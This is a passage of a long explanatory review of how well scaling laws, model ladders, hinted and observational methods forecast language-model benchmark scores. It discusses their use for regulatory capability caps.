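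Chance may also explain some cases in which larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if performance later recovers. Wei and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3 models repeated more of them as they grew, yet DeepMind's Gopher did much better than random guessing on a multiple-choice version once it reached 280 billion parameters. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of size in which larger models had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better with size. A developer therefore can't assume that a hazardous ability that declines across a series of small models will keep declining in larger ones.

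### Attempts to see a jump coming

An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such tiny success rates with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem until it has solved it once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

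Hu's team expected the success rate P to depend on the number of parameters N as follows:

P = exp(−c/N^α)

Here c and α are constants fitted to the small models. By this formula, every doubling of the model's size multiplies −ln P by the same factor. If one model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and a model twice its size solves it once in 10,000, −ln P falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. If this continues, the success rate will be 0.06% after the second doubling, 0.3% after the third, 0.9% after the fourth and 29% after the tenth. On a test with 100 problems of this difficulty, attempted once each, the first four models would most likely score zero, while PassUntil would show the trend from the beginning.

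Hu and colleagues trained models of 30 million parameters and upwards, and used them to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test before training it. The prediction was within 0.05% of the result. This is impressive, but the model was small, and on some other tasks the success rate rose faster than their formula allows. They could describe those curves afterwards but had not predicted them. Someone relying on the formula would have forecast too little ability, which is the kind of error that leads to a model exceeding its capability cap.

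PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses hide the tiny improvements. For long tasks, it can be too expensive. One attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, so 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million to $500 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but probably not by enough to make so many attempts routine.

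Snell and colleagues took a different approach: they trained weak models on the task itself. Further training of this kind, called fine-tuning, makes the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. More examples shift the jump further. The team therefore fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, recorded where the jump fell in each case, and fitted this curve:

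E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when a model would show the ability without fine-tuning, the researchers extended the curve down to the handful of examples a user might include in a question.

On four tests, including MMLU and the GSM8K math word problems, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. That would give useful warning if developers increased compute in small steps, but not if the next run used ten times as much as the last.

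An error of 0.1 nats can also be large. Under Hoffmann's published formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by that amount would take roughly 30 times as much compute, with parameters and data growing by the same factor. The same improvement takes less compute for the smaller models that Snell's team used, but applying the method to a frontier model would require far greater precision.

For a cap, the fine-tuned result may matter more. If a few hundred examples can bring out an ability in a weaker model, a thief or a customer who can fine-tune the model may have the ability well before it shows up in ordinary use. Snell's method also carries some risk, because a developer would have to collect examples of the hazardous task and train models to do it.

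The most recent attempt makes the test easier rather than changing the model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some of the words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Small models that scored near zero on the original test did better with hints, and accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became larger. Giving a model more hints had much the same effect as making it larger. The team could therefore fit one formula relating accuracy to both compute and hint size, then set the hint size to zero to forecast a large model's score on the original test.

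They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The team forecast this score to within 3 percentage points using the third method and only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute barely improved the scaling law's forecast.

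Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, simpler hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method was sometimes far off. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition, but the true score was 12%. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

Random seeds also affected forecast accuracy. The mean error of van Adrichem and colleagues' Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points with the original single seed for each compute budget, and 3.3 points when they averaged several seeds for most of the smaller budgets. Small runs take little compute, so developers who have to submit a forecast can repeat them with different seeds, though this doesn't remove the luck in the final large run.

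Hinting is the most promising of the three methods, since it gave warning much further ahead than fine-tuning and does not need 100,000 attempts. But the large models already existed, so these were tests on held-out results, not forecasts made before training. The largest Delphi model used a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Hinting also needs problems with worked solutions that people can follow. Van Adrichem's team have not tried it on safety tests, though they suggest that a hint in a long task could be the first part of a successful attempt.

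### When a hazardous task needs every step right

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported Schaeffer as suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. But jumps in ability could still do harm even if forecasters could predict them. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins the attempt. As the model's reliability on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of breaking in rises from 4% to 74%. A score that gives partial credit for 27 correct steps doesn't measure this chance, which is what matters to the network's owner. Snell and colleagues similarly object that the outcome of interest may itself be all-or-nothing in many situations that matter for policy.

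Schaeffer's theory does offer a way to predict such a jump. A developer can measure a model's reliability on single steps, forecast how reliable a later model will be, and calculate that model's chance of completing the whole task. However, the calculation magnifies errors in the forecast. If the developer forecasts 0.95 per step and the model reaches 0.97, its chance of completing 30 steps is 40% rather than 21%. For a task of 100 steps, the chance is 4.8% rather than 0.6%, eight times the forecast. A cap on long tasks therefore needs very accurate forecasts of reliability on individual steps.

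Measuring performance on each step of a task helps only with jumps caused by the scoring. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, the probability of a single token rose suddenly, so dividing the task into smaller steps would have given no warning.

The exact-match score can also make a model look safer than it is. If an attacker can retry after every failure, a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt has almost a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do even better. A cap set at a 50% success rate on one attempt would come too late for this kind of hazard. Such a cap would make more sense where the first failure alerts the defenders or uses up materials that the attacker cannot replace.

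## Controlled experiments that predict large models from small ones

Researchers can check a forecasting method by applying it to a model that they can test afterwards. The usual design is a model ladder, a series of small models trained in the same way:

1. Train the small models with one architecture and one mix of data, varying only their size and the amount of text.
2. Test each of them on the tasks of interest, and fit a curve that relates the scores to compute or loss.
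3. Extend the curve to a much larger model and read off the expected score.
4. Test the larger model, which played no part in the fit, and compare.

Ladders of small models take little compute because compute grows with the square of a model's size when parameters and data grow together. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. But the smallest models are also the hardest to train well. When the team picked training settings at random, 7.9% of the settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

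Studies report forecasting errors either in percentage points or relative to the actual score. If a forecast is 40% and the model scores 50%, the error is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the actual score.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They made two-stage forecasts. A formula much like Hoffmann's gave the loss L, and a second formula turned L into an error rate, the share of answers that are wrong:

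Err = ε − k · e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the small models. As loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops.

The team predicted the loss of two larger models to within 0.7%, using small models that took roughly 1/300 of the compute. Predicting task scores required a set of small models that took more compute, about 1/20 of the large model's. The table shows the relative error of their forecasts for three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

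| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% is off by 24 percentage points. Forecasts of the average across tasks are far more accurate, presumably because errors on single tasks go in different directions and mostly cancel. The 0.05% error for the average is also partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre's team left the largest of the small models out of the fit.

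Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to forecast performance on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens respectively. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. Its largest model used about 1/200 of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model.

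For each task, the team fitted Hoffmann's formula to the loss on the correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, as Meta had done for Llama 3.

| Task | 7 billion: forecast | 7 billion: actual | 13 billion: forecast | 13 billion: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
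| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four tasks but missed by 6.9 points on average on the other four. Both ARC tests came out 8 to 11 points above forecast, because the team overestimated the loss and underestimated the accuracy at a given loss. Twelve of the 16 forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a capability cap. This is weaker evidence of bias than 16 independent forecasts would be, since the forecasts for the two targets share a ladder and tend to miss in the same way.

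Unstable loss in a small model may be an early sign that a forecast is unreliable. Bhagia's team measured how much the largest ladder model's loss on each of ten tasks varied between its last ten saved versions. This variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the step from loss to accuracy. But one task, Winogrande, had both the largest variation and by far the largest error. Across the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.33.

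Prediction error also depends on the choice of method. When the team replaced the loss on correct answers with the loss on general web text, the relative error on ARC-Challenge for the smaller target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, while the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. They kept the original version because it did best on MMLU, the task they cared about most. They knew this only because they had already tested the target models. A developer forecasting an untrained model would have to choose a method without those results.

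### The disagreement since 2025

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested their models. Scores improved smoothly on only 18 (39%), following a curve that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. Gadre's average had covered only 17 tasks, and on each, at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance.

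Trends also changed with seemingly harmless choices, such as which text was used to measure loss. Researchers need a common text to compare the loss of models trained on different data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on web text. The order reversed when Lourie and his co-authors measured loss on computer code instead.

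They also compared Gadre's results with another team's on ten tasks that both had used, and found different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, Gadre's models first got better and then worse, or the reverse, as loss fell, while the other team's models improved steadily. The two teams' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together to reveal one.

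In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They skipped loss and related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

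−ln Q = A/C^α

They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one used with PassUntil, but with compute in place of parameters. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 40% when compute quadruples, it should reach 50% after a second fourfold increase and 59% after a third.

Krajewski's team fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 2.0 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K math problems. Scores on LBPP, a coding test, were low, so an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

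In a separate comparison, direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, and two kinds of two-stage forecast missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage curves often fitted the existing data better but predicted worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second stage magnifying errors from the first.

By contrast, Bhagia's team had found that their one-step formula did worse than the two-stage method on half the tasks and failed on CommonsenseQA, probably because it had seven constants to fit to only 16 finished models. Krajewski's team had only two constants to fit for each benchmark and far more runs, and for this test they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Whether one stage or two works better may therefore depend mostly on how many constants the data can support.

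Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast scores with a small neural network instead of a chosen formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores during the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 separate words of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

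The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, which are S-shaped curves from average loss to accuracy, even though Hu's team gave the logistic curves the advantage of knowing the true future loss. The network also worked on 13 tasks that the team had left out of its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, though it was trained on models with at most 1 billion. About 90% of the improvement came from using the record of past scores with a flexible model, and 10% from the word probabilities.

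Hu's network also gives error ranges, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, which is close to the calibration a regulator would need. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such ranges as a limitation of their own work. But Hu's network needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it cannot be used to decide whether to start that run. It could be useful for checks during training if someone has been testing the model on the hazardous task from the start.

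### How all of them can be right

The studies' forecasts varied widely in difficulty. In the table, reach is the target model's compute divided by that of the largest model used in the fit. For Hu's network, reach is the length of the full training run divided by the length of the part already observed.

| Study | Reach | What they forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 24 to 32 times | Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 3.6%, relative |
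| Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 times | Eight single tasks | 4 points on average, 11 at worst |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | Twelve single tasks | 2 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 times | 66 single tasks | 2 points on average |

Differences in how far the studies extrapolated probably explain much of the gap between Krajewski's errors and Bhagia's. When Bhagia's team cut the compute for their ladder of small models from 3.2% of the smaller target's compute to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Even a comparison of two designs can come out differently at much larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues (2026) compared two layer arrangements and found that one was better at every size they explored. Far beyond those sizes, the other would overtake it if each had its own loss floor, but not if the two shared a floor.

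The choice of tasks matters just as much. Krajewski's team used popular benchmarks and left out of the fit any run that scored within 5 points of chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted every task, including those on which Gadre's small models scored at chance. The 39% would have been different with another list of tasks, so it is not the share of useful tasks that anyone can forecast. It does suggest that forecasters should check whether performance on a new task scales predictably before assuming that it does.

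The training data must also stay the same between the small models and the large one. When Krajewski's team switched to C4, which is general web text, their formula still described question answering well, but the models scored at about chance on code and mathematics. A developer who trained small models on C4 and then added code and mathematics to the final run would have greatly underestimated the final model's ability in both. The reversals that Lourie and his co-authors found came from comparing models trained on different data, which Krajewski's team never had to do for its forecasts.

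Finally, a small prediction error can be less impressive than it sounds when scores vary little. Most small models score close to chance on MMLU, so always guessing the average score from Hu's training records would miss by only 3.9 points. Hu's network missed by 2.0 points, about half as much.

A developer can therefore expect to miss by a few points when forecasting a task on which its models are already improving, if it keeps the same data and increases compute five- or tenfold. With a hundredfold increase, a 10-point miss is plausible even on familiar exams. These studies provide no reliable error rate for cases where the data changes.

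### Tasks that need a written answer

Most of the abilities that worry regulators require the model to write out a solution, but none of Gadre's 46 tasks did. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied two tasks that do, GSM8K and a set of competition problems called MATH. They used saved versions of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and let each model attempt every problem many times. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded.

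The team tried to predict the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, in three ways: from compute, from parameters and tokens, and from the probability the model gave to a correct worked solution. All three were about equally accurate. The compute formula's forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth when the model had 10,000 attempts.

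Even then, the relative error levelled off at about 10%, for both one attempt and a hundred. The error is in the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it shifts the forecast proportionally more when success is rare. A 10% error puts the forecast between 47% and 54% if the true rate is 50%, but between 1.4% and 3.0% if the true rate is 2%.

The fitted constants are another reason for caution. For GSM8K, the formula based on parameters and tokens had a floor of 3.87 for the smallest number of attempts. Taken literally, this means that no model of this kind, however large, could solve more than about 2% of the problems with that many attempts. Yet Krajewski's larger models, which had less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model, scored somewhere near 58%, judging by the absolute and relative errors of the forecasts. A tenth of their training data was mathematical reasoning. A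 floor fitted to one family of models is therefore weak evidence of how well models trained on better data can perform.

The floor disappeared once the model had a few hundred attempts per problem, so repeated attempts can give earlier warning here too, as they did with PassUntil. Krajewski's team extended their formula to predict the chance of at least one success in several attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The forecasts for larger models and more attempts were off by 2.8 points on average.

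### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All the studies so far forecast base models. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the model learns from its own attempts, and these change as it improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how well such runs follow a curve, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU (graphics chip) time. They fitted this formula:

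R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply R rises. The curve is a sigmoid, so R rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

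In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the later scores followed it closely. They did the same with a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the first 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceilings agreed to within about 2 points either way.

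This is good evidence that a stable run will continue as it began, but much weaker evidence about a run that has not started. The forecast for the longest run began after half its compute had been used. The test problems were also 1,000 held-out examples from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs that processed only a few problems at a time, scores on these examples kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled, so the curve would have overstated what those models could do on other problems.

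The ceiling also depends on technical details. With one version of the training method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If a developer found this fix after submitting a forecast, the model could score 9 points above the forecast. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better in short runs can do worse in long ones. Some became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

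The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. The table shows two invented curves, both starting from 20% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half its gain at 17,500.

| GPU-hours | Score if the ceiling is 60% | Score if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 27.2% |
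| 4,000 | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 79.6% |

After 4,000 hours the two runs differ by less than 2 points, which ordinary noise could easily hide, but by 100,000 hours the gap is 23 points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) confirms that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run is long enough to level off. In that study, only the 20-million-parameter models had enough data to fit the full curve.

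In the same study, however, a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its final score for a given amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was more closely linked to that final score than to the score just before reinforcement learning began. If this holds for large models, developers could forecast loss from a ladder and then estimate the score after reinforcement learning, as long as they had already applied the same training to weaker models.

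Reinforcement learning can also change abilities it does not target. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle, the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

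In mathematics, the more common pattern was a higher score on one attempt but fewer problems solved in 1,024 attempts than before. A forecast for single attempts could therefore get even the direction of change wrong for an attacker who can keep trying. When Cheng's team extended fitted curves to later stages of training, the curves' reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

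Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate fitted laws for Craftax, a computer game. However, no single log-linear law described the best achievable performance throughout training, so a forecaster who saw only the early part could extrapolate a trend that doesn't hold later.

Khatri and colleagues leave two things for future work: training agents that act over many steps, and finding a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data together. Forecasting a model's capabilities before training would require that law, because R₀, A, B and C_mid all describe a model that does not yet exist.

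### Small models, familiar tests and missing hazards

The largest training run forecast with any of these ladders, Bhagia's larger target, used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Forecasts for frontier models could be more accurate, because larger models are less sensitive to their training settings, which should make their results more regular. But they could also be less accurate, because developers change their data and architecture between generations, and the most accurate forecasts here came from studies that held both fixed.

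The researchers also knew which tests they were forecasting and could exclude those that were hard to predict. Bhagia's team dropped BoolQ and Winogrande because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them. They also avoided questions that require picking a letter from a list of options, because models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters. These choices are sensible for studying a method, but a regulator cannot ignore a hazardous ability just because it improves irregularly with scale. A ladder also cannot forecast an ability for which nobody has written a test.

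None of the benchmarks measured an ability such as breaking into a computer network, and most of the small models would probably have scored zero on one that did. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. For a hazardous ability that has only just appeared in frontier models, that amount may be close to what frontier models use. If Schaeffer's hundredfold limit applied to such an ability, forecasting a run of 10^27 FLOP would require a model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which is already the EU's threshold.

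## Comparisons across many published models

A model ladder forecasts one developer's larger models, provided that the developer keeps to the same recipe. Companies and hobbyists have published thousands of finished models that anyone can test. Instead of training their own models, researchers who use the observational method collect the test scores of published ones, estimate how much compute went into each, and fit curves across all of them. They can study larger models than most universities could afford to train, and many that have been through post-training, but they can't control how the models differ.

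Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) named the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The table shows four of the roughly 100 models they collected.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (exam questions) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 3.4 × 10^23 | 69% | 40% |
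| Code Llama, 34 billion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 55% | 48% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58% | 49% |

BLOOM and Qwen1.5 took similar amounts of compute to train, but BLOOM barely beat the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Phi-2 did far better than BLOOM with about a seventeenth of the compute, not counting the compute used to generate its training text. A single curve predicting score from compute would fit these models badly.

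### A few abilities behind many scores

Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by modeling compute as affecting a few underlying abilities, which in turn determine scores. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component was roughly an average of all eight tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

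Their theory has two parts:

S = θ · log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

S stands for the three ability values and C for training compute. θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, so they differ between families. β and α describe the task and are the same for every family. Within a family, the first ability value rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation.

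The second formula is an S-curve. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to β·S + α, a model family that starts at 1.5% will reach 10%, 45% and 86% after the next three tenfold increases.

To test the theory, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They predicted where scores would start rising sharply on several tasks that Wei had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words, much more accurately than they could from compute alone. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, from models that scored at least 10% lower. The agent result is weaker evidence because they held out only the top few models.

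"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and they were checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts were fairly accurate, though somewhat off for math word problems that models answered without writing out their reasoning.

The formulas have a serious limitation for a capability cap, because they predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which existed only after GPT-4 had been trained and tested. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not translate directly to pretraining. A developer could estimate S for a planned model from the straight line for its family, but that again has the problem of extrapolating in two steps, and a new recipe may put the model on a different line. The method looks more useful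 for checking a partly trained model, where cheap benchmarks could indicate whether an expensive test of agent skills is worth running.

### The best score reliably reached at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford estimated how high scores get after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and tested more than 2,000 more models themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026. The set often includes several post-trained versions of one base model, and the team assigned each version the base model's compute.

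For each test, they fitted a curve that should have 98% of the models at or below it:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score the curve can take, L is the distance from y₀ to the curve's ceiling, and a and b determine where the curve rises and how steeply. The fitting procedure gives 49 times as much weight to an error when a model scores above the curve as when it scores the same distance below, which pushes the curve up towards the best models' scores.

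An upper boundary suits a cap better than an average does. Suppose models trained with some amount of compute average 40% on a hazardous task, the 98% boundary is at 60%, and the cap is 50%. A regulator who looked at the average would approve the run, even though a developer with a good recipe could easily exceed the cap. The average also falls whenever people publish more weak models, even though those models don't change what a good developer can achieve.

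The highest score ever recorded depends on how many models people happened to train, and on freak results. One post-trained version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next-best version scored 36%. Zhang's team didn't investigate the cause, but the model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", and they note that such spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions. A boundary at 98% mostly ignores a case like this, but it would also ignore a real breakthrough by a single developer, which is a drawback for a cap.

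The boundary is also based on an unusual group of developers. In early 2025, the leaderboard data included 197 models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 185 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only 10 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A frontier company differs from the typical developer who adapts small models, so it should expect its models to perform near or above the boundary.

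### Which boundaries held

Zhang's team grouped the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curves to the models in each period, and counted how many models from the next period scored above the curves.

| Test | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did the next generation stay within it? |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Yes |
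| MUSR (reasoning in several steps) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 82.8% | Not in the earliest comparison |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest competition problems) | 53.9% | No |

"Yes" means that the share of models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. If 96% are below the curve, 4% are above it, twice as many as intended. This share also doesn't show how far the models above it were from the curve. The error averaged 2.2 points over all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that didn't depend on compute.

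Still, the four stable boundaries are impressive, because developers were changing their post-training methods throughout. The boundaries also held for most of the models the team tested later, some released as late as March 2026. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly among models with a lot of compute.

The change is even larger when the team compares models by size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers have been training small models on more and more text, so better methods don't explain all of the increase. But a parameter limit chosen in the early period to keep models bad at mathematics would have failed completely.

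Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference between the two tests. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Finding and exploiting software flaws is likely to be more like mathematics, since a developer can automatically check whether an attempt worked and reward the model for success. If so, the stable boundaries are a poor guide to one of the abilities that regulators worry about most.

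### Practising for the test

Part of the apparent progress may come from models getting better at taking tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined what happens when developers include material that resembles a test in the training data. This is different from leaking the actual questions, and they do not consider it cheating. They compared 56 base models using this formula:

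A = r + k · max(0, log C − c) + d · N

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise above r, and k is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so d is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on the GSM8K math problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics examples. The difference shrank to about half a point on each benchmark.

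In a second experiment, the newer models had no advantage on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. They were 11 to 12 points ahead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. When the researchers scored MMLU answers by probability instead, the newer models' advantage there almost disappeared. So the newer models were mainly better at handling the multiple-choice format, and didn't necessarily know more.

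Qwen1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the extra training, but afterwards all three followed similar trends. This is a strong objection to reading capability directly from published scores, because it changes which model families look efficient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends beyond MMLU and GSM8K, and they examined five of the six tests that Zhang's team used. Some shifts in that team's boundaries could therefore reflect training for the tests.

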